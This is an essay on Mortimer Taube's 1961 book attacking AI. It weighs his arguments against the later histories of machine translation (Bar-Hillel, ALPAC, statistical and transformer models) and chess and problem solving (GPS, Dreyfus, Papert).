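# Mortimer Taube and the later critics of artificial intelligence: how his 1961 arguments have held up

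## Taube's 1961 argument and how it was received

Mortimer Taube (1910–1965) was an American philosopher and librarian who designed systems for finding scientific documents. In 1961, five years after the field of artificial intelligence (AI) held its founding conference at Dartmouth College, he published an early book-length attack on AI, *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*. Taube (1961) examined the evidence that a machine, existing or future, could translate languages, learn in the human sense, make decisions, or carry out any other intelligent operation that a person can, and concluded that thinking machines were a myth.

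Taube built much of his case on translation and chess. Computers now translate between languages and beat every human player at chess. This success alone does not show where his case went wrong, because his conclusion could mean either that nobody can get a computer to do such a task by writing down rules for it or that no computer can do it by any means. An assessment of his case depends on which of these he argued for and which he had grounds for.

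### Finding documents without reading them

Taube earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1935 (Bardi, 2024, *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*), and then qualified as a librarian. He worked at Duke University's library before moving to the Library of Congress in 1944 and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 (Vieira and Karpinski, 2024, *Mortimer Taube and his legacy*). Scientific reports were piling up, and in 1947 cataloguers took an average of two hours and twenty minutes to describe a single title. Taube wanted machinery for this work, and in 1949 he described a device that would carry catalogue cards on a moving belt past a photoelectric cell, photograph the wanted lines and lay them out as a page ready for printing. In 1952 he left government service for his own company, Documentation Incorporated, which went on to work for NASA and the US Air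 Force.

The company's best-known product, the Uniterm system, was a form of coordinate indexing. An older catalogue files a report under a compound heading that a librarian has composed beforehand, such as "Aluminium, corrosion of". In coordinate indexing the librarian gives each document a number and then enters that number under every single term that applies to it. Suppose two of the lists look like this:

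- Corrosion: 12, 31, 47, 58, 90
- Aluminium: 9, 31, 58, 73

Someone who wants reports on the corrosion of aluminium looks for the numbers that appear in both lists and finds 31 and 58. A search for corrosion without aluminium gives 12, 47 and 90. These searches use the operations of Boolean algebra, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 1953 Taube and his colleague Irma Wachtel published an analysis of the method in those terms.

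A punched-card machine can do the comparison, and so can a clerk who doesn't know what corrosion is, because the task only requires matching numbers. This also limits the method. If document 58 is about rusting steel bolts in an aluminium frame, the search still returns it, because the lists do not record how the two terms are related. A librarian had to understand the report when reading it before the search, and the searcher has to work out the rest afterwards.

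Taube ran into this limit himself. According to Vieira and Karpinski, he hoped in 1955 to build a system that would also retrieve documents associated with the ones a searcher had requested. He came to think that searching by association means searching for ideas, and so for meanings, whereas machines search for documents. By 1960 he was making the point outside his own field. In a letter to the journal *Science*, he complained that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had discussed chess-playing machines and learning machines together, which could lead readers to mistake a restricted simulation for the real thing.

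### The argument in steps

Taube sold the services of machines, so he did not object to machines as such. G. Jahoda (1962), of Esso Research and Engineering, briefly summarized the book's technical argument in a review for *College & Research Libraries*, and Bardi quotes the book's passages on science at length. Together, these sources give a four-step argument.

1. To get a computer to do a task, someone must first formalize it: state it as explicit rules over symbols, so that the machine can carry it out without knowing what the symbols mean.
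2. Translation, learning and meaning resist formalization. Translating language A into language B by rule would require that both languages break down into formal elements and that the elements of A and B match one to one, and Taube denied both. In chess he separated learning the rules of the game from learning to play it, and held that only the rules can be formal. Meaning he treated as a continuum that no logical unit can capture.
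3. Computers therefore cannot do these things, and researchers who report otherwise are describing machines that could exist as if they did. One of his main targets was the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program begun in 1957 by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon.
4. A science that works in this way needs critics from outside, all the more when the public is paying for it.

The first step fits coordinate indexing perfectly, which may be why it seemed so obvious to Taube. The argument's problems begin with the second step. Jahoda writes that attempts to formalize language and learning "have not been and are not likely to be successful", and that Taube concluded from this that neither can be mechanized. But past failures can at most support a prediction that later attempts will fail. To show that mechanization is impossible, Taube needed a reason why the attempts had to fail. The one-to-one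 condition was meant to provide that reason, but it is too strict. A rule can use the neighbouring words to translate the English "bank" as *rive* when "river" is nearby and as *banque* when "loan" is. Such rules don't require a one-to-one match, though they run into many other difficulties.

In the third step, Taube argued that when scientists accept explanations "merely on the basis that they could be true", "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition" (pages 46–47). Bardi likens this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, but the comparison only partly fits. The claim that a machine will translate Russian is highly testable, but in 1961 the test lay in the future and some researchers were already taking credit for success. Taube's principle is a sound objection to that habit, but it also applies to his own argument. Just as the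 lack of a known obstacle is no evidence that a thinking machine exists, the fact that nobody has built one is poor evidence that nobody can.

In the fourth step, Taube turned from AI to science at large. He wrote in the preface that science is an activity "carried out by men, not by demigods, nor even high priests", and that it should face the same sort of criticism as literature and the arts. He expected critics of science to be pilloried or, worse, ignored. Near the end of the book he set out a scale of dubious enterprises, from alchemy and phrenology through telepathy to psychoanalysis, opinion polling and the science of hotel keeping. He used it to show that neither public acceptance nor a place in the university guarantees that a field is sound. Bardi adds that Taube feared AI's promises would draw public money away from more pressing needs, but quotes no passage on this and gives no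 sums.

This last part of the argument does not depend on the first two steps, because researchers who announce a machine before they have built it are overclaiming even if somebody builds it later.

### Two ways to program a computer, and two kinds of claim

In 1961, AI and translation researchers relied mainly on hand-written rules, which are instructions people write in advance for situations they foresee. To write the rule for "bank" above, for example, someone has to think beforehand of rivers, loans, blood banks and banked turns.

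A learned model comes about differently. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and nobody writes a rule about banks at all. A training program gives the model an English sentence, compares the output with a French version by a human translator, and measures the error. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. For a single number *w* the step is

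*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × d*E*/d*w*

where *E* is the error, d*E*/d*w* is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small constant that fixes the size of the step. The program repeats this over a vast number of examples. The procedure is called gradient descent, and Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, names it as a typical computation of today's generative models, which in Roitblat's description treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind current chatbots, is a learned model that its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions.

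The idea already existed when Taube wrote. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple device for recognizing patterns, had been adjusting its numbers from examples since the late 1950s. But it could do very little, and Jahoda reports that Taube took chess as the classic case of machine learning.

Learned models expose an ambiguity in Taube's first step. Dreyfus (1972), the philosopher whose *What Computers Can't Do* became the best-known attack on AI, states the accepted view that a digital computer can in principle reproduce any process that people can formalize as instructions for handling discrete elements. Taube needed the converse, that a computer can reproduce *only* what people have formalized. This is true in one sense, because an LLM runs on an ordinary computer, which multiplies and adds by explicit rules and doesn't need to understand what the numbers stand for. But those rules formalize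 only the arithmetic, and the computer can translate even though nobody has stated the rules of translation.

So Taube's two steps can both be true only if "formalize" means something different in each. If it means giving the machine explicit operations, the first step holds, but Taube had not shown that translation or chess resists being formalized in this sense. He had fair evidence that they resist it in another sense, where people state the rules of the task itself, but then the first step is false. This objection does not address whether a program that translates also understands what it translates.

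One reading is a claim about methods, that this way of programming cannot do the task; the other is a claim about computers, that none can do it however people program them. LLMs are a counterexample to the claim that no computer will ever produce a good translation, but not to the claim that hand-written rules never will.

Later sceptics have often criticised particular methods rather than computers in general. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but added that the failure did not prove this sort of AI impossible. Roitblat's thesis that generative models cannot reach artificial general intelligence covers only "current and foreseeable" models. Taube's position is harder to classify because summaries of it differ. Bardi presents the objection to GPS as a criticism of rule-based algorithms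 that had lost touch with the way people solve problems in context. Vieira and Karpinski attribute a broader claim about computers to Taube, summing up one of his main theses as the view that machines cannot think because they will only ever handle human language as a code. In Jahoda's summary, Taube starts by criticising the methods and goes on to criticise the computers themselves.

### Reviewers, an ally and a label

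Jahoda's review was respectful but slightly wary. Jahoda thought Taube wrote "interestingly, often amusingly", but the tone of the argument made Jahoda doubt that Taube had the detachment a critic needs. Taube had partly conceded this in his introduction, where he excused the book's more devious passages with a hunting metaphor: "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound". Jahoda also noted that, on what Jahoda called an unsophisticated level, librarians could take the book as reassurance that their jobs were safe, since machines that cannot handle language cannot write abstracts or compile indexes.

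Saul Cass and C. D. Gull reviewed Taube's book for *American Documentation* in 1962. Gull had worked for Taube at Documentation Incorporated and co-written the 1952 paper that introduced the Uniterm system, so he was hardly a neutral reviewer. Richard Laing and Walter Reitman also reviewed the book that year.

More senior support came from Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who was concerned with research funding. Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, observed that US government spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, so governments would eventually have to choose between whole fields of science. The expert panels that advised them were badly placed to help with this choice. A panel of oceanographers can judge whether a colleague will do a piece of oceanography well, but it shares the field's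 enthusiasms and will always ask for more oceanography; "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Scientific journals had a similar weakness, since referees tend to share the unstated assumptions of the people they referee. Weinberg then asked whether anyone could develop a true art of scientific criticism, and cited Taube as a writer who insisted that the undertaking was useful. He was drawing on the fourth step of Taube's argument, which a reader can accept in full and still expect computers to translate.

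McCorduck was less kind to Taube in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. She placed him in a chapter called "Us and Them", just ahead of the one on Dreyfus, and introduced him as "the first extremist", a label that describes his temperament more than his argument. In the same chapter summary she wondered why AI provokes people to extremes, and held that the critics "give the lie to the idea that science is a disinterested enterprise", which is much what Taube had said about the scientists.

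### What the revival has revived

Interest in Taube has returned in the past few years. Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, presented him as a mostly forgotten insider who criticized AI on behalf of the public good, and concluded that much of his criticism "remains relevant today" despite technical change. Bardi says Taube's insights remain relevant too. Chatbots now translate on request, which may make this view seem hard to defend, so it matters which part of his criticism Garvey and Bardi have in mind.

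Garvey draws the conclusion from Taube's analysis of GPS and other "thinking machines" as social constructions, whose standing researchers built up by the way they talked about them. Bardi says more explicitly that Taube's warning against promising too much remains relevant, as do his questions about scientific authority and public funds. Bardi applies the lesson to quantum computing and gene editing as readily as to AI. Since the criticism fits gene editing equally well, it cannot be a criticism of formalization. Neither scholar's case for Taube's relevance supports or depends on the claim that computers cannot translate or learn.

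But they still depend partly on the technical record. Bardi sums up the pattern Taube saw as "overpromise and underdeliver", and whether a field has underdelivered is a factual question that has to be checked again for each field and each decade. Researchers can promise too much in 1961, and their field can still deliver it sixty years later by another method. In that case Taube was right about the conduct of the researchers he criticized, but Bardi's phrase no longer describes the field.

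Bardi also credits Vieira and Karpinski with the view that Taube foresaw the limits of a purely mechanistic approach to intelligence, but their own conclusion is more cautious. They write mainly about his place in information science, and on AI they only suggest a parallel between his reflections and present discussions.

### Did the later critics know him?

Taube's arguments often sound like those of three more famous critics: Dreyfus, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher John Searle. There is little evidence that they had read him. The index of Dreyfus's 1972 book has no entry for Taube. Dreyfus does cite an essay by Paul Armer that replied to Taube and other critics of AI, so he may well have known of Taube, but this doesn't show that he borrowed Taube's arguments. Whether Weizenbaum or Searle had read Taube is an open question. Bardi discusses Taube alongside Popper,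 Thomas Kuhn, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse, but doesn't mention Weizenbaum or Searle.

Taube is also missing from the productive critics of AI named by the sociologist Collins (2021) in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*. Collins distinguishes productive criticism, which starts from inside a field and tries to change its practitioners' minds, from criticism aimed at an outside audience. The paper lists Weizenbaum, Terry Winograd, Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman as productive critics, but says the list is not meant to exclude anyone. Taube would be hard to classify. He knew information machinery from the inside, as Garvey stresses, but he wrote for the public that paid for the research, and he probably had little hope of converting researchers whose field he ranked near alchemy.

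Without a citation, one can speak only of resemblances, though some are close. In the preface to Dreyfus's book, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote that, since science asks for public support, "the public has a claim on critical analyses of science". Taube had asked for the same thing eleven years earlier, but Oettinger does not mention him.

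## Machine translation from 1961 to the present

Translation had the most money and publicity behind it of the tasks that Taube said machines could not do. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that turned Russian sentences into English. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) gives its vocabulary as 250 words and its grammar as six rules. In the press release, quoted in *Quand Abel tue Caïn* (2024), Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, conceded that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning might be an accomplished fact in important fields. No machine could do this when Taube's book came out seven years later.

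### Taube's claim and its premise

According to Jahoda, Taube concluded that mechanizing translation "is not possible", without limiting the claim to any period or method. As worded, this is a claim about computers, but his reason applied only to translation by matching formal elements. In Scaruffi's summary, Taube thought that a formalized language is a code, and that a code is not the language people speak.

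Taube was right to reject the idea that translating a language is like converting a code. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the research on machine translation, had found it tempting to treat a Chinese book as an English book in "the Chinese code". In a code such as Morse, three dots stand only for S, so a clerk with a table can convert a message in either direction without needing to understand it.

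Taube's argument depends on a premise about sameness of meaning. Whoever draws up a table for translating Russian has to decide when a Russian phrase means the same as an English one. A translator decides this by understanding both, but a machine that handles only symbols cannot, so someone would have to define sameness of meaning formally, as a test the machine could apply to the symbols themselves. Nobody had such a definition in 1961, and nobody has one now. But to conclude that no machine can translate, Taube also had to assume that a machine can match meanings only if somebody has first defined sameness of meaning.

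### "The box was in the pen"

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, reached a similar conclusion. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person working on machine translation full-time; by 1958 there were about 250 (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, *Machine Translation*, 2024). In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he told the US Office of Naval Research that it was unreasonable to aim for fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation as good as a competent human's with no human help. He published his main argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

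In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" could mean a writing pen or a playpen, which a French translator would render as *stylo* or *parc*. The translator cannot choose by grammar, because both are nouns that fit after "in the", or by using a dictionary, which only lists the two senses. A reader chooses by knowing that a toy box is perhaps thirty centimetres wide, a writing pen about one and a playpen a metre or more, and that nothing fits inside a smaller thing. A French child who has never heard the word "pen" knows this too, so it is not knowledge of English.

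A programmer could add a rule that "pen" means a playpen whenever "box" is nearby, but the rule would mistranslate "The pen was in the box". Bar-Hillel expected such patches and thought there would always be another example they got wrong. He also rejected Weaver's suggestion that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. He agreed that this works for intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world to interpret the surrounding words, but a computer had no such knowledge.

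Some researchers hoped to use a thesaurus, which files words by topic, so that a program could pick the sense whose topic recurs nearby. Bar-Hillel answered with two sentences:

- The pen was in the inkstand.
- The inkstand was in the pen.

Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that chooses meanings by topic takes "pen" to be the writing tool both times and gets the second sentence wrong. Taube's indexing system could not tell such sentences apart either.

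Masterman (1959), who led a Cambridge group that worked with thesauri, replied to the first version of the argument within three months. She called it "all but self-refuting", arguing that experience showed English speakers themselves did not understand the test sentence. The sentence is puzzling on its own, but much less so after the story about the toy box. If people do misread it, a machine has a lower standard to meet, but this does not explain how a machine could meet that standard.

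Other colleagues asked why one could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly worth discussing. He argued that people know infinitely many facts, since someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine and so on. This is the weakest part of his case. As he noted, people infer these extra facts and do not store them, so a finite store with some means of inference would do. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how. The lack of a serious proposal in 1960 does not justify his statement that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen".

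His warning about partial success was sounder. Suppose a program has settled the translation of all but four words in a twenty-word Russian sentence, and each of the four has three possible renderings. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible translations, down from tens of thousands. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort already spent, even though the reduction looks like most of the work.

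Taube thought the difficulty lay in moving from one language to another. Bar-Hillel placed it earlier, in working out what the English means, so it would remain even if the two languages matched perfectly. Bar-Hillel's argument is better because he identified what machines lacked, which gave later researchers something to test.

### Bar-Hillel's second thoughts and the ALPAC report

Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, called complete automation "wholly utopian". His new example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where only someone who knows the physics can tell whether the protons are slow too. He also compared human and machine translation on price and time. A page of Russian science might cost two pounds to translate by hand and about the same by machine. If a hundred scientists each need six minutes to read the human version and twelve to read the poorer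 machine version, the machine saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading.

In the same article he wrote that some in the field saw an impasse, with little hope of escape "without a radical change in the whole approach", which implies that the methods were at fault. Yet he dismissed one such change, the use of machines that learn, as premature at best.

Nine years later, in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1971) still thought the attempt to match a good human translator had "led to a dead end". But he admitted he had used "high quality" far too absolutely, since what satisfies one reader in one situation may not satisfy another. He suggested that a poor translation might become acceptable if the reader could ask the computer questions about it, as people can now do with a chatbot.

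By then the US government had largely stopped paying for the research. In 1964 the agencies that funded it had asked for a review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Oettinger, who later wrote the preface to Dreyfus's book, was a member. The committee examined the cost, speed and quality of machine output and the supply of human translators, which it found ample. The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

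The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. After eight years the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

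Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. The report supported Taube's claims about the researchers' promises and the results of their methods, but not his claim that the goal was impossible, because "no predictable prospect" is a forecast and the committee's case rested largely on cost. The loss of funding also makes the next two decades poor evidence for Taube, since a poorly funded field will make little progress whether or not its goal is achievable. Specialists did not associate the point with him either. In a survey of the field, Josselson (1971) credited Bar-Hillel with first pointing out how difficult fully automatic high-quality translation was.

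Rule-based translation survived on a smaller scale. In 1964 Peter Toma demonstrated SYSTRAN, a Russian–English system that went into wide use. Centrone and colleagues illustrate the weakness of such systems with two sentences: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program that analyses one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird (*Il a vu son canard*), because the clue that it is a verb comes in the next sentence.

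### Learning from other people's translations

Researchers had considered a statistical approach long before it worked. Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) includes a section criticizing what he saw as the overestimation of statistics. Around 1990 a group at IBM revived the approach, using large collections of texts that people had already translated, such as the debates of the Canadian parliament.

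To see how a program can find matching words in such texts, suppose it has two pairs of phrases, "blue pen" with *stylo bleu* and "red pen" with *stylo rouge*. At first it treats every pairing of words within each pair of phrases as equally likely. *Stylo* pairs with "pen" twice and with "blue" and "red" once each, so the program gives "pen" a probability of 2/4, or 0.5, as the partner of *stylo*. On the next pass it uses these estimates to reweight the pairings. It now matches "blue" more strongly with *bleu* and "red" with *rouge*, and the probability for "pen" rises to 0.6. With further passes, that probability approaches 1.

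To translate an English sentence *e*, the program looks for the French sentence *f* that makes this product largest:

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

The program estimates P(*f*), the probability of *f* as a piece of French, from French text alone. It estimates P(*e* | *f*), the probability of the English given that French, from the paired texts. By Bayes' theorem, their product divided by P(*e*) is the probability of *f* given *e*, and P(*e*) is the same for every candidate.

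Taube's premise fails here because the program translates without anyone having defined sameness of meaning for it. Human translators matched the meanings when they translated, and the program recovers those matches from the pairs of original and translated texts. People still do the understanding beforehand, as they did for Taube's index.

Statistical translation handles Bar-Hillel's sentence, "The box was in the pen," poorly. Members of parliament who mention a pen nearly always mean a writing pen, so a program trained on their debates will tend to choose *stylo*. Nearby words can help. In an illustration by Centrone and colleagues, "football" makes the French verb for ducking nine times as probable a translation of "duck" as the word for the bird. But "box" is a weak clue unless the training texts mention boxes in playpens often enough.

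### Words as numbers that depend on context

Neural networks, which took over translation in the mid-2010s, replaced the tables of word pairs with long lists of numbers. Each word starts with the same list wherever it occurs, and the network then adjusts the list to fit the context. In the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, a step called attention does much of this. The network computes three further lists for each word: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. When it updates word *i*, the weight it gives to word *j* is

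*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over all the words *m* that the network can consult. The weights add up to 1. The network uses them to take a weighted average of the value lists and adds the result to what it already had for word *i*.

In a simplified example, each word has one made-up number, negative for writing and positive for places where children play. The value for "pen" is −0.4, because the writing sense is more common, while the values for "box" and "toy" are 0.8 and 0.9. Averaging them with weights of 0.5 for "pen", 0.3 for "box" and 0.2 for "toy" moves "pen" to −0.20 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.22, on the playpen side. A real model has thousands of such numbers for each word, and nobody assigns their meanings.

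One round of averaging would still fail on "The inkstand was in the pen" because, as with the thesaurus, "inkstand" favours the writing sense of "pen". Transformers also encode the position of each word, which distinguishes the two inkstand sentences, and they repeat the process through many layers with other calculations in between. An early layer can combine "in" with the words for the object inside and the thing around it, and a later layer can use the result to revise the representation of "pen". Training sets all the weights by gradient descent, so programmers don't have to anticipate such sentences.

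Early neural translators learned mainly from paired texts, like the statistical systems before them. An LLM also learns from vast amounts of ordinary text in many languages, which gives it the knowledge Bar-Hillel thought a computer could not have, without anyone compiling a universal encyclopedia or entering the width of a toy box. People write about toddlers throwing toys out of playpens and about pens leaking in shirt pockets. Picking up these regularities helps a model predict the next word, so training tends to adjust the model's numbers to reflect them.

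When an LLM processes the story about John, the earlier words "toy box" and the phrase "was in the" shift the numbers representing "pen" towards the enclosure sense, and *parc* becomes a more probable French continuation than *stylo*. Weaver was partly right that the surrounding words settle the meaning, but the program has to draw on a great deal of other text to interpret them.

### How good the translations are now

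Current chatbots interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence as a playpen, but this is weak evidence by itself. The sentence has been in print since 1960, often with the answer beside it, and was probably in an LLM's training data. The 1954 demonstration shows the risk of trusting chosen examples. Scaruffi compares one of its sentences, which called international understanding "an important factor in decision of political questions", with Google's 2016 version, which has "the decision of political issues". Judged by this example alone, sixty years of research had barely improved machine translation.

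Tests on unfamiliar text are more informative. In WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, professional annotators mark the errors in the output. The organizers subtitled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". The 2025 competition covered thirty language pairs. Ordinary passages had become too easy to separate the best systems, so the organizers selected harder ones and subtitled that year's findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

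The remaining weaknesses are consistent with how the systems learn. A model has less to learn from in a language with little written text, and Centrone and colleagues report that systems generally translate better into English than out of it. Literature is difficult for another reason, since a translator may have to preserve an ambiguity that a program would resolve. *Quand Abel tue Caïn* uses the biblical story of Cain and Abel as a case study of what AI translation misses. Literature is a poor test of Bar-Hillel's argument, though, because he confined himself to scientific and technical texts and said he was not qualified to discuss literature.

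Bar-Hillel also held that a machine that sometimes makes errors of the "pen" kind still needs a human editor. That remains sensible advice for a contract or a drug label. But publishers have human translators' work checked too, so needing an editor does not distinguish machines from human translators.

Taube's claim about computers is therefore false. Machines translate unfamiliar text between many languages, often very well, without the formal definition of sameness that he thought they would need. His claim about methods has held up much better. Developers used hand-written rules to build SYSTRAN, which was useful, but in sixty-five years nobody has used such rules to match a competent translator across ordinary texts. This record of failure does not prove his claim, and Bar-Hillel explains the failure better than Taube does, arguing that a rule-writer has no practical way to write down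 everything that readers know about boxes and pens.

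## Chess, problem solving and mathematics: Taube and Dreyfus

The history of machine translation is consistent with Taube's claim about methods, since hand-written rules failed and learned models later succeeded. Chess is a bigger problem for Taube, because the first program to beat a reigning world champion in a match relied mainly on search and hand-written rules.

### How the General Problem Solver worked

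GPS compared the present state with the goal, picked the largest difference, applied an operator that reduced it, and repeated. LispCast's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* traces this loop to the Logic Theorist, an earlier program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that proved theorems in logic. Suppose GPS has to turn "Q or not P" into "if P then Q", and has two operators:

- Swap turns "A or B" into "B or A", which changes the order.
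- Rewrite turns "not A or B" into "if A then B", which changes the connective.

The programmers have ranked a difference of connective above a difference of order. The program then runs as follows.

1. It compares the two expressions and finds that they differ in both connective and order. It picks the connective.
2. Rewrite would remove that difference, but works only on an expression that begins with "not". The program therefore takes on a subgoal, to bring "not P" to the front.
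3. The present state differs from the subgoal only in order, so the program applies swap and gets "not P or Q".
4. It applies rewrite, gets "if P then Q", finds no difference left and stops.

Nobody wrote that sequence into the program. This was an advance, because a programmer could now write a program to solve a problem without knowing the solution. But people supplied the expressions, the operators, the ranking and the list of which operator reduces which difference. Peter Norvig, in a textbook quoted in *GPS vs ATP* (2017), calls GPS a "grandiose vision" of one program for any problem, "given a suitable description", and producing that description was much of the work.

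The loop can also mislead. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) mentions that GPS solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through the shortest solution, two people have to row back, so a program that accepted only moves towards the goal would get stuck there.

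In Bardi's account, Taube treated GPS as a case of scientific overreach because its makers presented a program that worked in controlled settings as a simulation of human problem solving in general. This helps to explain the title of Garvey's article, *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*. The title makes sense only as a remark about the program's name, since the program itself did exist. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that solved some formal puzzles once people had prepared them, but nobody had one that could solve problems in general.

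Taube's charge fits Simon's 1957 speech much better than it fits the later papers. In the speech, Simon said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and that create". In 1961 Newell and Simon wrote only that GPS was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking, and in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained unsolved.

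### Chessmen of unfamiliar design

In his 1960 letter to *Science*, Taube objected that a chess program could not recognize chessmen of an unfamiliar design. A person given such a set can soon start playing. The programs of the time received positions as symbols, so they could not recognize chessmen of any design.

Taube also argued that a machine cannot see an empty line. To find out whether a rook on a1 can reach a8, a program checks the six squares in between, whereas a player just looks. He accepted that the calculation approximates looking but denied that the two are the same, and he concluded that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He did not deny that a machine could choose good moves, so a computer's victory over the world champion does not refute him. But blind people play chess, and strong players can play without seeing the board, so seeing the pieces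 cannot be part of what playing chess means.

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, answered Taube in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. Armer held that intelligence has many dimensions, so a program can be good at choosing moves even if it is hopeless at recognizing shapes. To Armer, Taube's objection was like denying that the Wright brothers flew on the grounds that they could not cross a continent.

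Armer also described a discussant who would accept that machines think only after one had proved Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for three centuries. Hardly any human being could meet that standard. Armer wanted a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time but that machines might one day manage. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he added that even if machines had an upper limit, nobody had evidence that existing machines were close to it.

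Armer showed that Taube's conclusion did not follow, but Taube had picked a hard problem. Chess Programming Wiki's *Piece Recognition* describes the task as turning an image of a board into a position that a computer can read. In 2021 Georg Wölflein and Ognjen Arandjelović built a program that finds the board in a photograph, straightens it into a grid, and uses one neural network to pick out the occupied squares and another to name the pieces. It needed two photographs of the starting position to adapt to a new chess set, and then read 99.83 per cent of squares correctly. If the errors are independent, about one board in ten would contain a mistake. A person given an unfamiliar chess set may well identify the pieces in the same way, by their starting squares.

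### What Dreyfus added

Dreyfus first attacked AI in a talk at RAND in 1964. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found early success on easy tasks followed by unexpected difficulties. He wrote that pattern recognition had not had even the early successes. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960 and, by his account, had not improved since.

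Taube had already accused the field of promising too much and compared it to alchemy. Dreyfus added an account of what people do when they are not following rules, using the AI researchers' own records of people thinking aloud as evidence. One chess player began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus thought it implausible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece in turn. In his view, the player took in the whole board at once, and cues at the edge of attention made one part of it look promising. He called this "zeroing in", and he called the working through of moves that followed "counting out", the only one of the two that programs could do.

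Dreyfus found a similar gap in GPS. A person working on the same logic problem as the program saw that a step would merely undo an earlier one, and went back to correct the earlier step. Newell and Simon conceded that nothing in GPS corresponded to this. They also had a planning method that let a program sketch a route using only the eight essential operators out of twelve, but the programmers decided which ones were essential. Dreyfus argued that if a second program had to decide, it would need a third to supply the distinction, and so on without end. This is a good argument against writing everything down in advance, but it does not address the possibility that a program might learn the distinction from examples by adjusting numbers, with no higher program to instruct it.

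His example from everyday life was betting on horses. A program can consider a horse's age, jockey and past results, but now and then the result depends on an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner. No program can check all such facts, and one that ignores them will sometimes do worse than a person.

On this basis Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | His forecast for digital computers |
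|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorizing nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Riddles; translating natural language; recognizing distorted patterns | Totally intractable |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; draughts; theorems in decidable mathematics | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess; go; theorems in undecidable mathematics | Possible only to a small extent |

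In his 1972 book, Dreyfus gave more weight to the body. He argued that because people have bodies and needs, some things in a familiar situation already matter to them and others do not, so they do not select the relevant facts from a neutral list.

Dreyfus was more precise than Taube about which machines he meant. He accepted that the brain is a device that produces intelligence, and even that a digital computer could in principle simulate it, though he thought the calculation would take impossibly long. His claim, which events could test, was that digital computers could not in practice do the work in the second and fourth areas, where progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

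### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied in a long and abusive memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). His main complaint was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that every algorithm would fail. For instance, Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not search an enormous list of facts in time, as though it had to read every item. But people don't read a whole telephone directory to find one number, and a program that repeatedly halves an alphabetical list of a million names needs about twenty comparisons to find one.

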